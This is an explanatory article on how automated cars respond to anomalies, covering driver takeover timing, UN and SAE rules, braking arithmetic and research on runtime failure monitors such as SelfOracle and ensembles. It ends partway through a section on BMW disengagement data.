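# When a self-driving car detects an anomaly: driver takeover and automatic corrective control

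## What happens when a self-driving car meets something it cannot handle

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a person working the controls. Some are private cars that drive themselves along stretches of motorway while the owner stays in the driver's seat. Others are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in that seat. Nearly every such system has operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for (engineering standards call these the operational design domain). An anomaly is a fault, an unfamiliar input or a situation outside those conditions that may make the system drive wrongly. The car can respond by asking a human to drive, by braking or steering itself to avoid harm, or by bringing itself to a stop.

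Roadworks are an everyday example. On 5 November 2026 three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from all California freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the encounters involved no injuries or collisions. An earlier recall had followed 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). By the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

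Suppose instead that a private car is approaching the cones at 120 km/h while its owner reads. The obvious response is to ask the owner to take over. The car sounds a tone and shows a message, and the owner looks up, finds a gap in the next lane and merges. A human driver can follow a makeshift sign or a worker's wave, so this tends to give the best result when it works. But the handover takes time, and the owner must be awake.

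If a lorry hides the cones until the last moment, there is no time for any of that, and the car has to brake hard or swerve on its own. This corrective control may prevent a crash, but the car is still facing a closed lane, and somebody has to drive it out. If the owner is asleep and doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops, on the hard shoulder if it can get there and otherwise in its lane. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, which is a reason to ask the driver to take over before stopping.

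A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it must rely on automatic correction and stopping. Both depend on the car recognizing in time that the closure is a problem, and on Route 101 neither kept the three cars out of the closed area.

### Who watches the road and who steps in

A car's level of driving automation determines whether it may rely on a human. The engineering standards body SAE International defines levels 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), based on the roles that the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle each play. Two of those roles matter for anomalies. A person or a system has to watch the road, and a person or a system has to be the fallback, which steps in after a failure or when the car leaves its operating conditions.

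| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (Level 2 is partial automation) | The driver, throughout | The driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The system | The fallback user, when the system asks |
| 4 and 5 | The system | The system |

The driver may look away from the road at Level 3 but not at Level 2. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the approval rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible for control at all times. Because the driver is already supposed to be driving, an anomaly involves no formal handover. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* gives the British statutory test for the same boundary, under which a car drives itself when it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be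 monitored, by an individual".

Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback. SAE International (2016) treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. A Level 3 system can handle everything within its operating conditions and still have no safe way of dealing with some exits from them, so it requests that a person take over. This person, the fallback user, must be qualified and able to drive. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a shared dictionary of automated-driving terms, adds that the user must also respond to an evident failure of the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, without waiting for a request from the system. Levels 4 and 5 do not assume such a person. Level 4 works only within set conditions, a limit that Level 5 does not have.

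Corrective control can be present at any level of this scheme. A car with only automatic emergency braking remains at Level 0. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) explains that this is because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the driving system's job.

### Four kinds of anomaly

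The right response depends mostly on how much time remains before harm, and on whether the trouble lies in the car, in the software's picture of the scene, or in the road ahead. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) works through much of this for one type of system. It covers automated lane keeping, the Level 3 technology that drives a car along motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. (A wider regulation for automated driving systems, which the United Nations (2026) circulated in July, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.)

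Hardware and software failures are the most familiar kind. If a single sensor fails, the system can usually keep driving for a while with the remaining sensors, but it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the fault. The driver can then drive normally because the car itself still works. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit, the system may start stopping the car immediately, because it might not be able to drive safely for the seconds a driver needs to take over. A severe failure of the vehicle itself, such as its brakes, power supply or a tyre, is worse. Asking the driver to take over helps less in this case because the car is hard for anyone to control. The system should still try to make a safe handover possible, but it cannot rely on one.

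Leaving the operating conditions, as when heavy rain sets in, the lane markings disappear, or the motorway ends, is less serious than a fault. The car still works and a competent driver could continue without difficulty, so the system should first request a takeover and stop only if the driver doesn't respond. A Level 4 car has to manage without the driver, so in practice it must stay within its operating conditions or stop before leaving them.

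Inputs unlike the training data are harder to handle. Engineers train much of the software that interprets camera images on a large collection of scenes, and its output is most reliable for similar scenes. When a scene is quite different, perhaps one with a worker carrying a stop sign across a half-closed lane, the software may misinterpret it with high confidence. This can happen even though no component has failed and the car may still be within its stated limits.

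The United Nations rules for Level 2 acknowledge that a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and they rely on the driver to compensate. The rules for lane keeping at Level 3 instead require the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand control back. This is difficult with unfamiliar inputs, because the software that has to recognise the problem may be the same software that has misread the scene. A separate monitor can help by watching the driving system or its inputs while the car drives and raising an alarm when it detects a problem.

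It is less clear how the car should respond to this kind of alarm than to the others. Slowing down early is probably the best first step, because moderate braking requires little knowledge of the scene and gives everyone more time. The car can ask the driver to take over at the same moment. Automatic swerving looks like the worst choice, because the car would need to know what is in the next lane, and the alarm means that its picture of its surroundings may be wrong.

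The case for automatic action is clearest when a collision is imminent, which the lane-keeping regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. For a stationary obstacle, the corresponding distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, this is 111 metres, which the car covers in 3.3 seconds. A person looking up from a book could hardly understand the scene and brake well in that time, so the car must act by itself, with full braking if necessary and an evasive manoeuvre where appropriate. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving, since a near miss is not in itself a reason to call the driver.

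A single event can fall into several of these categories. A lane closure takes the car out of its operating conditions if the system was not designed to handle roadworks. An unusual layout of cones and temporary markings may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the car does not detect the closure until it is 100 metres away, a collision is imminent, and the appropriate response is to brake rather than ask the driver to take over.

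### Planned and unplanned events

The lane-keeping regulation divides events that require a driver to take over into planned and unplanned ones. A planned event is in the system's data beforehand, such as the exit where the driver intends to leave the motorway. An unplanned event is not known in advance but is likely enough that designers must provide for it. The regulation's examples include road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a truck.

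For a planned event, the system can choose when to request a takeover. The regulation requires it to do so early enough that, if the driver never responds, the car will have stopped before the event. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins an automatic stop, and it should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At a steady 120 km/h, it covers 333 metres during the wait and needs another 139 metres to stop. The system must therefore make the request about 470 metres before the exit.

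When there is debris in the lane, the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects the debris, and how far away its sensors detect it determines how much time the driver has. Better information can make some unexpected events predictable. If a road authority publishes a lane closure and the car's map includes it before the trip begins, the system can warn the driver as early as it would for an exit.

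### The timeline of a takeover

Several intervals overlap in the seconds after an alarm, and researchers have not always used the same names for them. The terms below distinguish these intervals.

- Lead time runs from the monitor's alarm to the crash or departure from the road that would follow without action.
- A takeover request is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. UN rules use the term transition demand.
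- Takeover time runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input.
- The time budget runs from the request to the point at which the system can no longer cope.
- A minimum risk manoeuvre is an automatic manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in the safest place it can reach.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others measure it until the driver makes a deliberate input. They chose the deliberate input, which experimenters usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel. One of their reasons was that the time to get hands and feet ready changes little from one situation to another, probably because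 it is largely reflex, so it is a weaker sign of whether the driver has understood what is happening.

Liang and colleagues also split the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input. The driver still needs this time to check the mirrors, find a gap and complete the manoeuvre.

The table shows the timing of the roadworks example, assuming that nobody has yet slowed the car or changed its course. The private car is again travelling at 120 km/h, with a lane closure 333 metres ahead and a parked works lorry 67 metres beyond the start of the closure. The delays before the request and before the driver's input are invented for illustration.

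| Seconds after the alarm | What happens | Distance to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor raises its alarm | 400 m |
| 0.5 | The system issues the takeover request | 383 m |
| 3.5 | The driver makes a first deliberate input | 283 m |
| 5.8 | Last chance to stop before the closure at 4 m/s² | 206 m |
| 8.7 | Last chance to avoid the lorry at 5 m/s² | 111 m |
| 10 | The closure begins and the system can no longer cope | 67 m |
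| 12 | The car would hit the lorry | 0 m |

The lead time is 12 seconds and the time budget is 9.5 seconds. The takeover time is 3 seconds, which leaves 6.5 seconds of the budget as a buffer. To stop before the closure without braking harder than 4 m/s², the driver must start braking within the first 2.3 seconds of that buffer.

If the system waited the full 10 seconds for the driver to respond without slowing down, the minimum risk manoeuvre would begin 10.5 seconds after the alarm, with the car already inside the closure and less than two seconds from the lorry. The lane-keeping regulation therefore lets the car slow down during the takeover request, and even stop if something blocks its path. It also requires the system to be able to stop short of a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. When an unplanned event is close, the car therefore has to begin braking while the request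 is still sounding. Braking also gives the driver more time to respond, since each metre takes twice as long to cover at 60 km/h as at 120 km/h.

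## How much time a handover needs and how much there is

A handover is safe only if all of its steps fit into the time before the car reaches the hazard:

detection delay + takeover time + manoeuvre time ≤ time to the hazard

Timing starts when the hazard first comes within range of the car's sensors or appears in its map data. The detection delay runs from then until the takeover request, and manoeuvre time covers the stop or lane change that follows the driver's first input. The takeover buffer must therefore be at least as long as the manoeuvre.

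ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the same condition for faults in a car's electronics. The time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time between the fault and the hazardous event it would cause (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024)). A handover adds the driver's response time, which is usually much longer and harder to predict than the computer's.

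### What sets each term

Detection delay begins with the sensors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can have a latency of up to 100 milliseconds, according to *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a paper on a dataset from driverless racing. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car covers 3.6 metres in that time. The system must then recognise the object and determine that it cannot handle the situation. Where the calculations below include a detection delay, they assume half a second for all of this, which is probably optimistic for strange scenes. An alert may also never come. When researchers injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driving system, about 30.5% of the hazardous scenarios produced no alert (*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018)).

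Takeover time depends on the driver's state and on whether the driver expects the request. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, measured a mean of 2.63 seconds among people who knew what they would have to do. They multiplied this by 1.35, a correction used in earlier work, to estimate 3.55 seconds for an unexpected request. At 130 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in the additional 0.92 seconds.

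The time a manoeuvre takes depends on what the driver has to do. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 simulator drivers 7 seconds to take over at 100 km/h and change lanes around a crash. Everyone avoided a collision, but drivers did best and felt safest when 5 to 6 seconds were left after their first input. Those figures come from a single lane change on a two-lane motorway with at most 20 vehicles per kilometre, so a harder manoeuvre may well need more time.

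The time to the hazard assumes that the car holds its speed, but a braking car covers less road each second. A stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds but covers only the distance the car would travel in 4.5 seconds at its initial speed. The braking time in the condition is therefore the speed divided by twice the deceleration.

### The distances at 130 km/h and 60 km/h

The most demanding case is a driver who never responds. During the ten-second wait in the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, a car at a steady 130 km/h covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop, for a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 metres during the wait and 35 metres while braking.

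The last column of the table gives the shortest forward detection range that the regulation accepts for a system with that maximum speed.

| Speed | 10-second wait | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total (rounded) | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

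The waiting distance grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 130 km/h, the wait still accounts for more than two thirds of the total, which limits the benefit of braking harder at the end. Doubling the deceleration to 8 m/s² would save only 82 metres, whereas braking gently at 2 m/s² while the request is sounding would cut the total from 524 to about 294 metres. However, the car would be down to 58 km/h by the end of the wait, with motorway traffic coming up behind it.

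### Sensor range as the limit

The required detection ranges are far shorter than the totals because the United Nations bases them on a car that brakes by itself at 5 m/s², with no time allowed for a driver to respond. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres. The other 20 metres of the required 150 give the system about half a second to detect the obstacle and react.

Real sensors can reach further. Waymo (2024) puts the range of its sixth-generation sensor set at up to 500 metres, which is still less than 524 metres. The company's robotaxis have no driver to wait for, but Waymo's figure is a useful upper reference point.

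A sensor can also detect an object from farther away than the car can identify it. The regulation counts only the range at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear. *A2RL Vmax* reports that modern lidar can return points from 500 metres away, while most current 3D detection methods aim for high accuracy only out to 50 to 80 metres.

In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) trained existing detection models on motorway data from a lorry whose lidar reached 400 metres. They scored the models by average precision, which falls when a model misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. A model combining lidar and cameras scored 32% within 50 metres and 23% between 150 and 250 metres. A camera-only model scored 36% and 0.3% at the same distances. These are research models designed for city driving, and a manufacturer's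 own system may do better.

Many models divide the surroundings into a grid, and the memory this takes grows with the square of the range. Coarser cells use less memory but can miss small debris and lost cargo, which no map will show in advance. In *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025) store only the occupied cells to extend detection to 250 metres, which they consider the minimum for driving above 100 km/h.

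That minimum is meant for the car's planning and braking. With 250 metres of reliable recognition and no detection delay, a car that waits ten seconds at constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance only from speeds up to 72 km/h. The limit is 46 km/h with 150 metres and 125 km/h with 500 metres.

### An obstacle first seen at 200 metres

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach the obstacle in 5.5 seconds. The table shows how hard the car must brake to stop in time, depending on how long it continues at 130 km/h before braking.

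| Delay before braking | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 5.1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 7.1 m/s² |
| 4 s | 11.7 m/s² |

A car that brakes at once can stop quite gently. After a two-second delay, the situation meets the regulation's definition of an imminent collision, and after four seconds the tyres cannot provide the necessary grip even on a dry road. At 2.65 seconds, the average takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues, the driver would need to brake at 6.2 m/s², and any detection delay would increase that figure.

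So the car has to respond to this obstacle by itself. It can still request a takeover at the same moment, and braking steadily to a stop over the 200 metres gives the driver 11 seconds instead of 5.5. But the car must stop even if the driver doesn't respond.

### Which hazards suit a handover

In practice, the car should hand over control for hazards it has information about well ahead, and rely on automatic correction for everything else. At 130 km/h, a lane closure shown in the map data 2 kilometres ahead is 55 seconds away, which is enough time for a slow driver to take over and for a full automatic stop if the driver does nothing. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), which describes the company's Level 3 system, notes that map data such as traffic events can give the car information from far beyond the range of its sensors.

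Like a distant obstacle, the failure of a single sensor leaves time for a handover. It comes without warning, but the remaining sensors can guide the car until the driver takes over.

Mercedes-Benz states that in urgent hazards its system brakes or steers by itself without relying on the driver, even when a takeover request is already active. Its examples are a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, a slower vehicle that suddenly merges and a large box that appears in the road. The method for setting time budgets in the simulator study by Liang and colleagues is likewise meant for situations that are not time-critical, and it excludes sudden cut-ins.

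This boundary depends heavily on speed. At 60 km/h, an obstacle 200 metres away is 12 seconds away, and waiting the full ten seconds before stopping takes only about a metre more than the distance available. The original United Nations regulation limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. It now allows 130 km/h, at which the problem is much harder on these numbers.

### Slippery roads and moving traffic

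A car's deceleration under braking cannot exceed the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by 9.81 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. At 130 km/h, the shortest possible braking distance is 89 metres at a coefficient of 0.75, 166 metres at 0.4 and 332 metres at 0.2. Below a coefficient of about 0.41, the car cannot reach the 4 m/s² assumed for an automatic stop.

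The United Nations accepts that its minimum detection ranges are too short for slippery roads and requires the system to lower its maximum speed to match the available grip and detection range. With a range of 150 metres, a delay of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.2, that speed is about 84 km/h. Rain can reduce the detection range as well as the grip, in which case the car has to slow down further.

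If the hazard is moving, the time to reach it depends on the closing speed. A lorry doing 80 km/h, 200 metres ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, is 14.4 seconds away. If the car holds its speed for ten seconds while the driver takes over, the gap shrinks by 139 metres, and slowing to the lorry's speed at 4 m/s² uses another 24. That leaves enough room for a handover, though a system in working order would normally slow down and follow the lorry.

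The gap to a vehicle ahead at the same speed stays constant until that vehicle brakes. If both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h, two seconds apart, and can brake equally hard, the one behind must start braking within two seconds of the one in front to avoid a collision. An average takeover takes longer than that, so the regulation requires the system itself to avoid this collision, unless the vehicle ahead has just cut in and shortened the gap.

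For cut-ins by a slower vehicle that holds its speed, the United Nations sets a threshold that has the same form as the timing condition. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

as long as the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The fraction is the braking term at 6 m/s², which leaves 0.35 seconds for everything else. With a closing speed of 50 km/h the threshold is 1.5 seconds, far too short for a person who has been reading.

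### How an average makes a design fail

Takeover times usually have a long tail, in which a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues warn in their review that a time budget based on the mean can leave these drivers too little time to act. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* likewise criticises handover research for moving away from inclusive design towards mean and median values.

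The error is easy to make with reasonable-looking numbers. A designer might add half a second for detection to the review's averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds for the buffer. The total is 9.15 seconds, so at 130 km/h the car would need to recognise a blocked lane 330 metres ahead.

UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research body, describes a simulator test with 60 people. After a very distracting drive, it took 7 to 8 seconds for 90% of them to switch off the automation, and the rest took longer. Switching off is not quite the same as a first deliberate input, but it is close enough for this purpose. A driver who takes 8 seconds has 0.65 seconds left in the designer's budget, and the obstacle is 23 metres away. Even on dry asphalt, the car needs almost four times that distance to stop. Allowing for this driver raises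 the total to 14.5 seconds, or 524 metres, the same distance as the ten-second wait and stop.

A published safety judgement about openpilot has the same weakness. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* compared the average time from alert to hazard, which ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds, with an average driver reaction time of about 1.8 seconds. But an average of 2.71 seconds can include many individual cases below 1.8, and the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre after reacting.

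The other terms can also be much longer than usual. It is better to calculate the total for many realistic combinations of values, and count how often it exceeds the time available, than to add up the slow value of every term. That sum would be too cautious if the terms varied independently, because slow detection, a slow driver and a slippery road would seldom coincide. The terms aren't fully independent, however, so the combinations need to reflect how they vary together. Heavy rain, for example, can both delay detection and lengthen the stop.

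No time budget will cover every driver, because some will be asleep or ill and will never respond. The fixed wait before an automatic stop therefore limits the time allowed for a takeover. A designer who budgets for the full wait and the stop after it doesn't need to know how long the slowest driver would take.

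## Detecting the anomaly early enough

These calculations allow half a second for detection, which is realistic only if something in the car detects the problem. In an unfamiliar scene, a separate monitor has to do this. How useful a monitor is depends largely on its lead time and the number of false alarms it raises per hour of ordinary driving. A designer can nearly always improve one by making the other worse.

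### How SelfOracle works

Much of this research builds on SelfOracle, a monitor for neural networks that steer by camera. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. SelfOracle analyses the same images as the driving network without looking inside that network, so engineers can add it to a car without changing the driving software.

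Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. The researchers trained it only on images from normal driving, which in their case meant sunny weather. It learned to rebuild sunny scenes well, and it does worse on scenes with darkness, rain or fog. The reconstruction error measures how much worse:

error = average over all pixels and colour channels of (original value − rebuilt value)²

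Even on a sunny road, this error varies from one image to the next, so the monitor needs a rule for what counts as unusually high. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This distribution describes positive quantities with a long tail of high values, which suits a sum of squared pixel errors. Estimating the false alarm rate by counting high errors would have been unreliable, because they are rare in normal driving. The estimate would be zero for any threshold above the highest recorded error.

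The designer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, ε, and the fitted curve gives the threshold that normal errors exceed with that probability:

threshold = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F is the cumulative gamma distribution. In the researchers' worked example, the distribution has shape parameter 15 and rate parameter 392, so the average error is 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. Raising the threshold by about a sixth therefore cuts expected false alarms to a fifth.

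Finally, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few images before comparing it with the threshold. Without this smoothing, a single odd image could set off an alarm even though it would hardly affect the steering.

### What the test showed

The researchers tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. Three driving networks (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) each drove three tracks under eight conditions: the sunny weather of the training data, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. That made 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 48 km/h. The researchers counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

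The team cut the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in the window that ended about four seconds before a failure. The best version detected 77% of failures. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each new image with a sample of training images, detected 33%.

The paper's headline figure of predictions up to six seconds in advance comes from a further check, in which the researchers moved the window earlier and found that performance fell only slightly. They advise caution because the bad weather on their tracks built up gradually by design. A scene could therefore look strange well before the car failed, which would not happen with a sudden hazard such as a box falling from a lorry.

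All of the scoring used recordings. No alarm led to a handover or a correction, and the simulator put the car back on the track after each crash. The 77% is the share of failures that SelfOracle predicted, and nobody knows how many of them a driver or an automatic system could have prevented.

### False alarms per hour

The results for Nvidia's steering network DAVE-2 show the trade-off in choosing a threshold. They come from a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution.

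| Accepted false alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms in normal windows | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 4.2% | about 50 |
| 1% | 55% | 0.3% | about 4 |

The last column follows from the window length. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, and 4.2% of 1,200 is about 50. The conversion is rough because the windows varied somewhat in length and the researchers counted alarms in quick succession as one.

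Fifty false alarms an hour is one every 72 seconds. A driver who looks up each time and finds an empty, sunny road will soon stop looking up. Even four an hour could far outnumber the real failures. If, for illustration, a car would fail once in every 100 hours of driving, the driver would get about 360 false alarms in that time at the stricter threshold and have a 55% chance of a real one, so roughly one alarm in 660 would be genuine. At the more sensitive threshold, it would be one in 6,600. Drivers would therefore have good reason to ignore the alarm, even though doing so would be dangerous.

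The false alarm rate would have to fall to about six per million windows for half of the alarms to be genuine at 76% detection. A stricter threshold won't achieve this, because Stocco and colleagues found that detection fell close to zero when they lowered the accepted false alarm rate below 1%. One variant of SelfOracle, which predicted each image from the preceding ones, raised almost no false alarms on normal drives but caught only about 10% of failures.

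### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a scene is, but danger depends on whether the car is about to hit something or leave the road. The error can therefore be high while the car copes well with its first snowfall, and low just before it crashes on a road it has driven a hundred times.

SelfOracle's results show the first kind of mismatch. On drives with added darkness or bad weather, the false alarm rate for DAVE-2 at the more sensitive threshold was 13.4%, more than three times the rate in normal conditions. Two thirds of the alarms on those drives came in windows that didn't lead to a failure within the required time. Some may have been very early warnings of a later crash, but in many cases the scene was unusual and the car handled it.

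In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella traced many false alarms on ordinary roads to scenes that were normal but rare in the training data. They compared each alarm with how well the car was driving at the time, measured for instance by its distance from the centre of the track. If the car was driving well, they treated the alarm as probably false and retrained the autoencoder with extra weight on those images, which required no human labelling.

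In the most successful version, the average number of likely false alarms per track fell from 149 to 3, and the monitor detected 91% of failures in rain three seconds ahead, up from 73%. However, the new test drives used the same tracks and sunny weather as the retraining images, while a real car keeps encountering new roads. Too much retraining can also teach the autoencoder to rebuild scenes that the driving network can't handle, which would make the monitor miss real failures.

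### Attention maps and ensembles

A monitor that looks only at images can't detect a fault in the driving network. One way around this is to use attention maps, which show which parts of the image influenced the steering. *ThirdEye*, by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, derives three alternative alarm scores from these maps: the map's average intensity, its change from one image to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. The alarm threshold comes from a gamma distribution, as in SelfOracle.

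Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty in the driving network's output. In an ensemble, engineers train several copies of the network from different random starting points and compare their steering angles. A wide spread suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to steer in that scene. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it many times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of units switched off.

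*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these methods on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some failures happened in moderate or severe bad weather. Others happened when deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 drove on familiar sunny roads, so they involved no unfamiliar input. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three warning times.

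| Monitor | Detected 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Faulty networks only, 3 s ahead | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 98% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 88% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 91% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 41% | 60% |

SelfOracle missed most of the failures of faulty networks at three seconds, as expected, since its only input was images of a sunny road. ThirdEye caught nearly all of them, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. The ensemble did well on both detection and false alarms. It also took under 5 milliseconds per image, whereas ThirdEye took about 100 times as long as the ensembles.

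These figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because Grewal and colleagues chose the threshold for each that worked best on the test data. Ensembles can also miss errors in a way this test could hardly expose. The copies learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake, which keeps the spread between them small.

Attention maps may be more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising one. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video and uses its attention weights to highlight the dangerous region. The smaller versions produced the most tightly focused maps, usually centred on the expected point of impact.

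### Predicting collisions directly

A monitor meant to detect danger can learn from examples of it. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one on simulated drives with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their monitor reads the messages passed between Apollo's parts, which contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, Apollo's own planned path and its control commands. It uses five successive sets of messages to estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. Each estimate takes 2.5 milliseconds, well within the typical control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

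They tested it on a motorway where other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly, and at a junction where Apollo has to cross conflicting traffic. With the threshold set to accept false alarms on 5% of safe frames, the monitor gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. The next table also shows how many safe drives had a false alarm, calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues published.

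| Accepted false alarm rate per frame | Motorway collisions detected | Safe motorway drives with an alarm | Junction collisions detected | Safe junction drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

The setting that gave 4.2 seconds of warning also raised an alarm on 84% of the motorway drives that ended safely. Those drives averaged about 22 seconds, and the researchers had designed them to be hazardous, so the rate on a quiet motorway would presumably be much lower. At the 5% setting, requiring an alarm in three frames in a row only reduced the number of safe drives with an alarm from 42 to 39.

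A false alarm rate per frame is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many separate alarms occur. At 20 frames a second, a 1% rate means false alarms in 720 of the 72,000 frames in an hour. Those frames could form a single alarm lasting 36 seconds or 720 separate ones.

The results of the comparison methods again show that danger does not always look unusual. Cheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, in the manner of SelfOracle, on Apollo's messages from drives without collisions. On the motorway, at the 5% setting, it flagged only 11% of the frames that preceded a collision, because a car cutting in too close was not very different from ordinary traffic. A simple rule based on time to collision (the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed) missed all 25 motorway collisions. It caught every collision at the junction, but with a median warning of only 1.1 seconds.

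A monitor that learns from collisions may miss kinds of collision that were absent from its training. To address this, Cheng and colleagues search for simulated scenarios in which the monitor's predictions are worst, then retrain it on them. After six hours of this, the share of dangerous frames it detected at the 1% setting rose from 25% to 48% at junctions and from 25% to 32% on the motorway.

A monitor may be able to predict driving failures without access to the inside of the driving software. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared two monitors that predict when a neural network's planned path for a car will be badly wrong. The score was the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. A monitor that read the network's internal state scored 0.868, while one that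 used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. This is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor a supplier's closed software, but the score covers all possible alarm thresholds at once and doesn't show how early a monitor would warn or how many alarms it would raise per hour.

### Tests on real roads

Real crashes of automated cars are too rare to train a monitor on, so researchers often use disengagements, the moments when the automation switches off or the driver overrides it. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, collected 2,549 of them from six months of BMW test drives on city streets and motorways around Munich, including drives in snow, rain and fog. Kuhn trained neural networks to distinguish the ten-second stretches before disengagements from an equal number of uneventful stretches.

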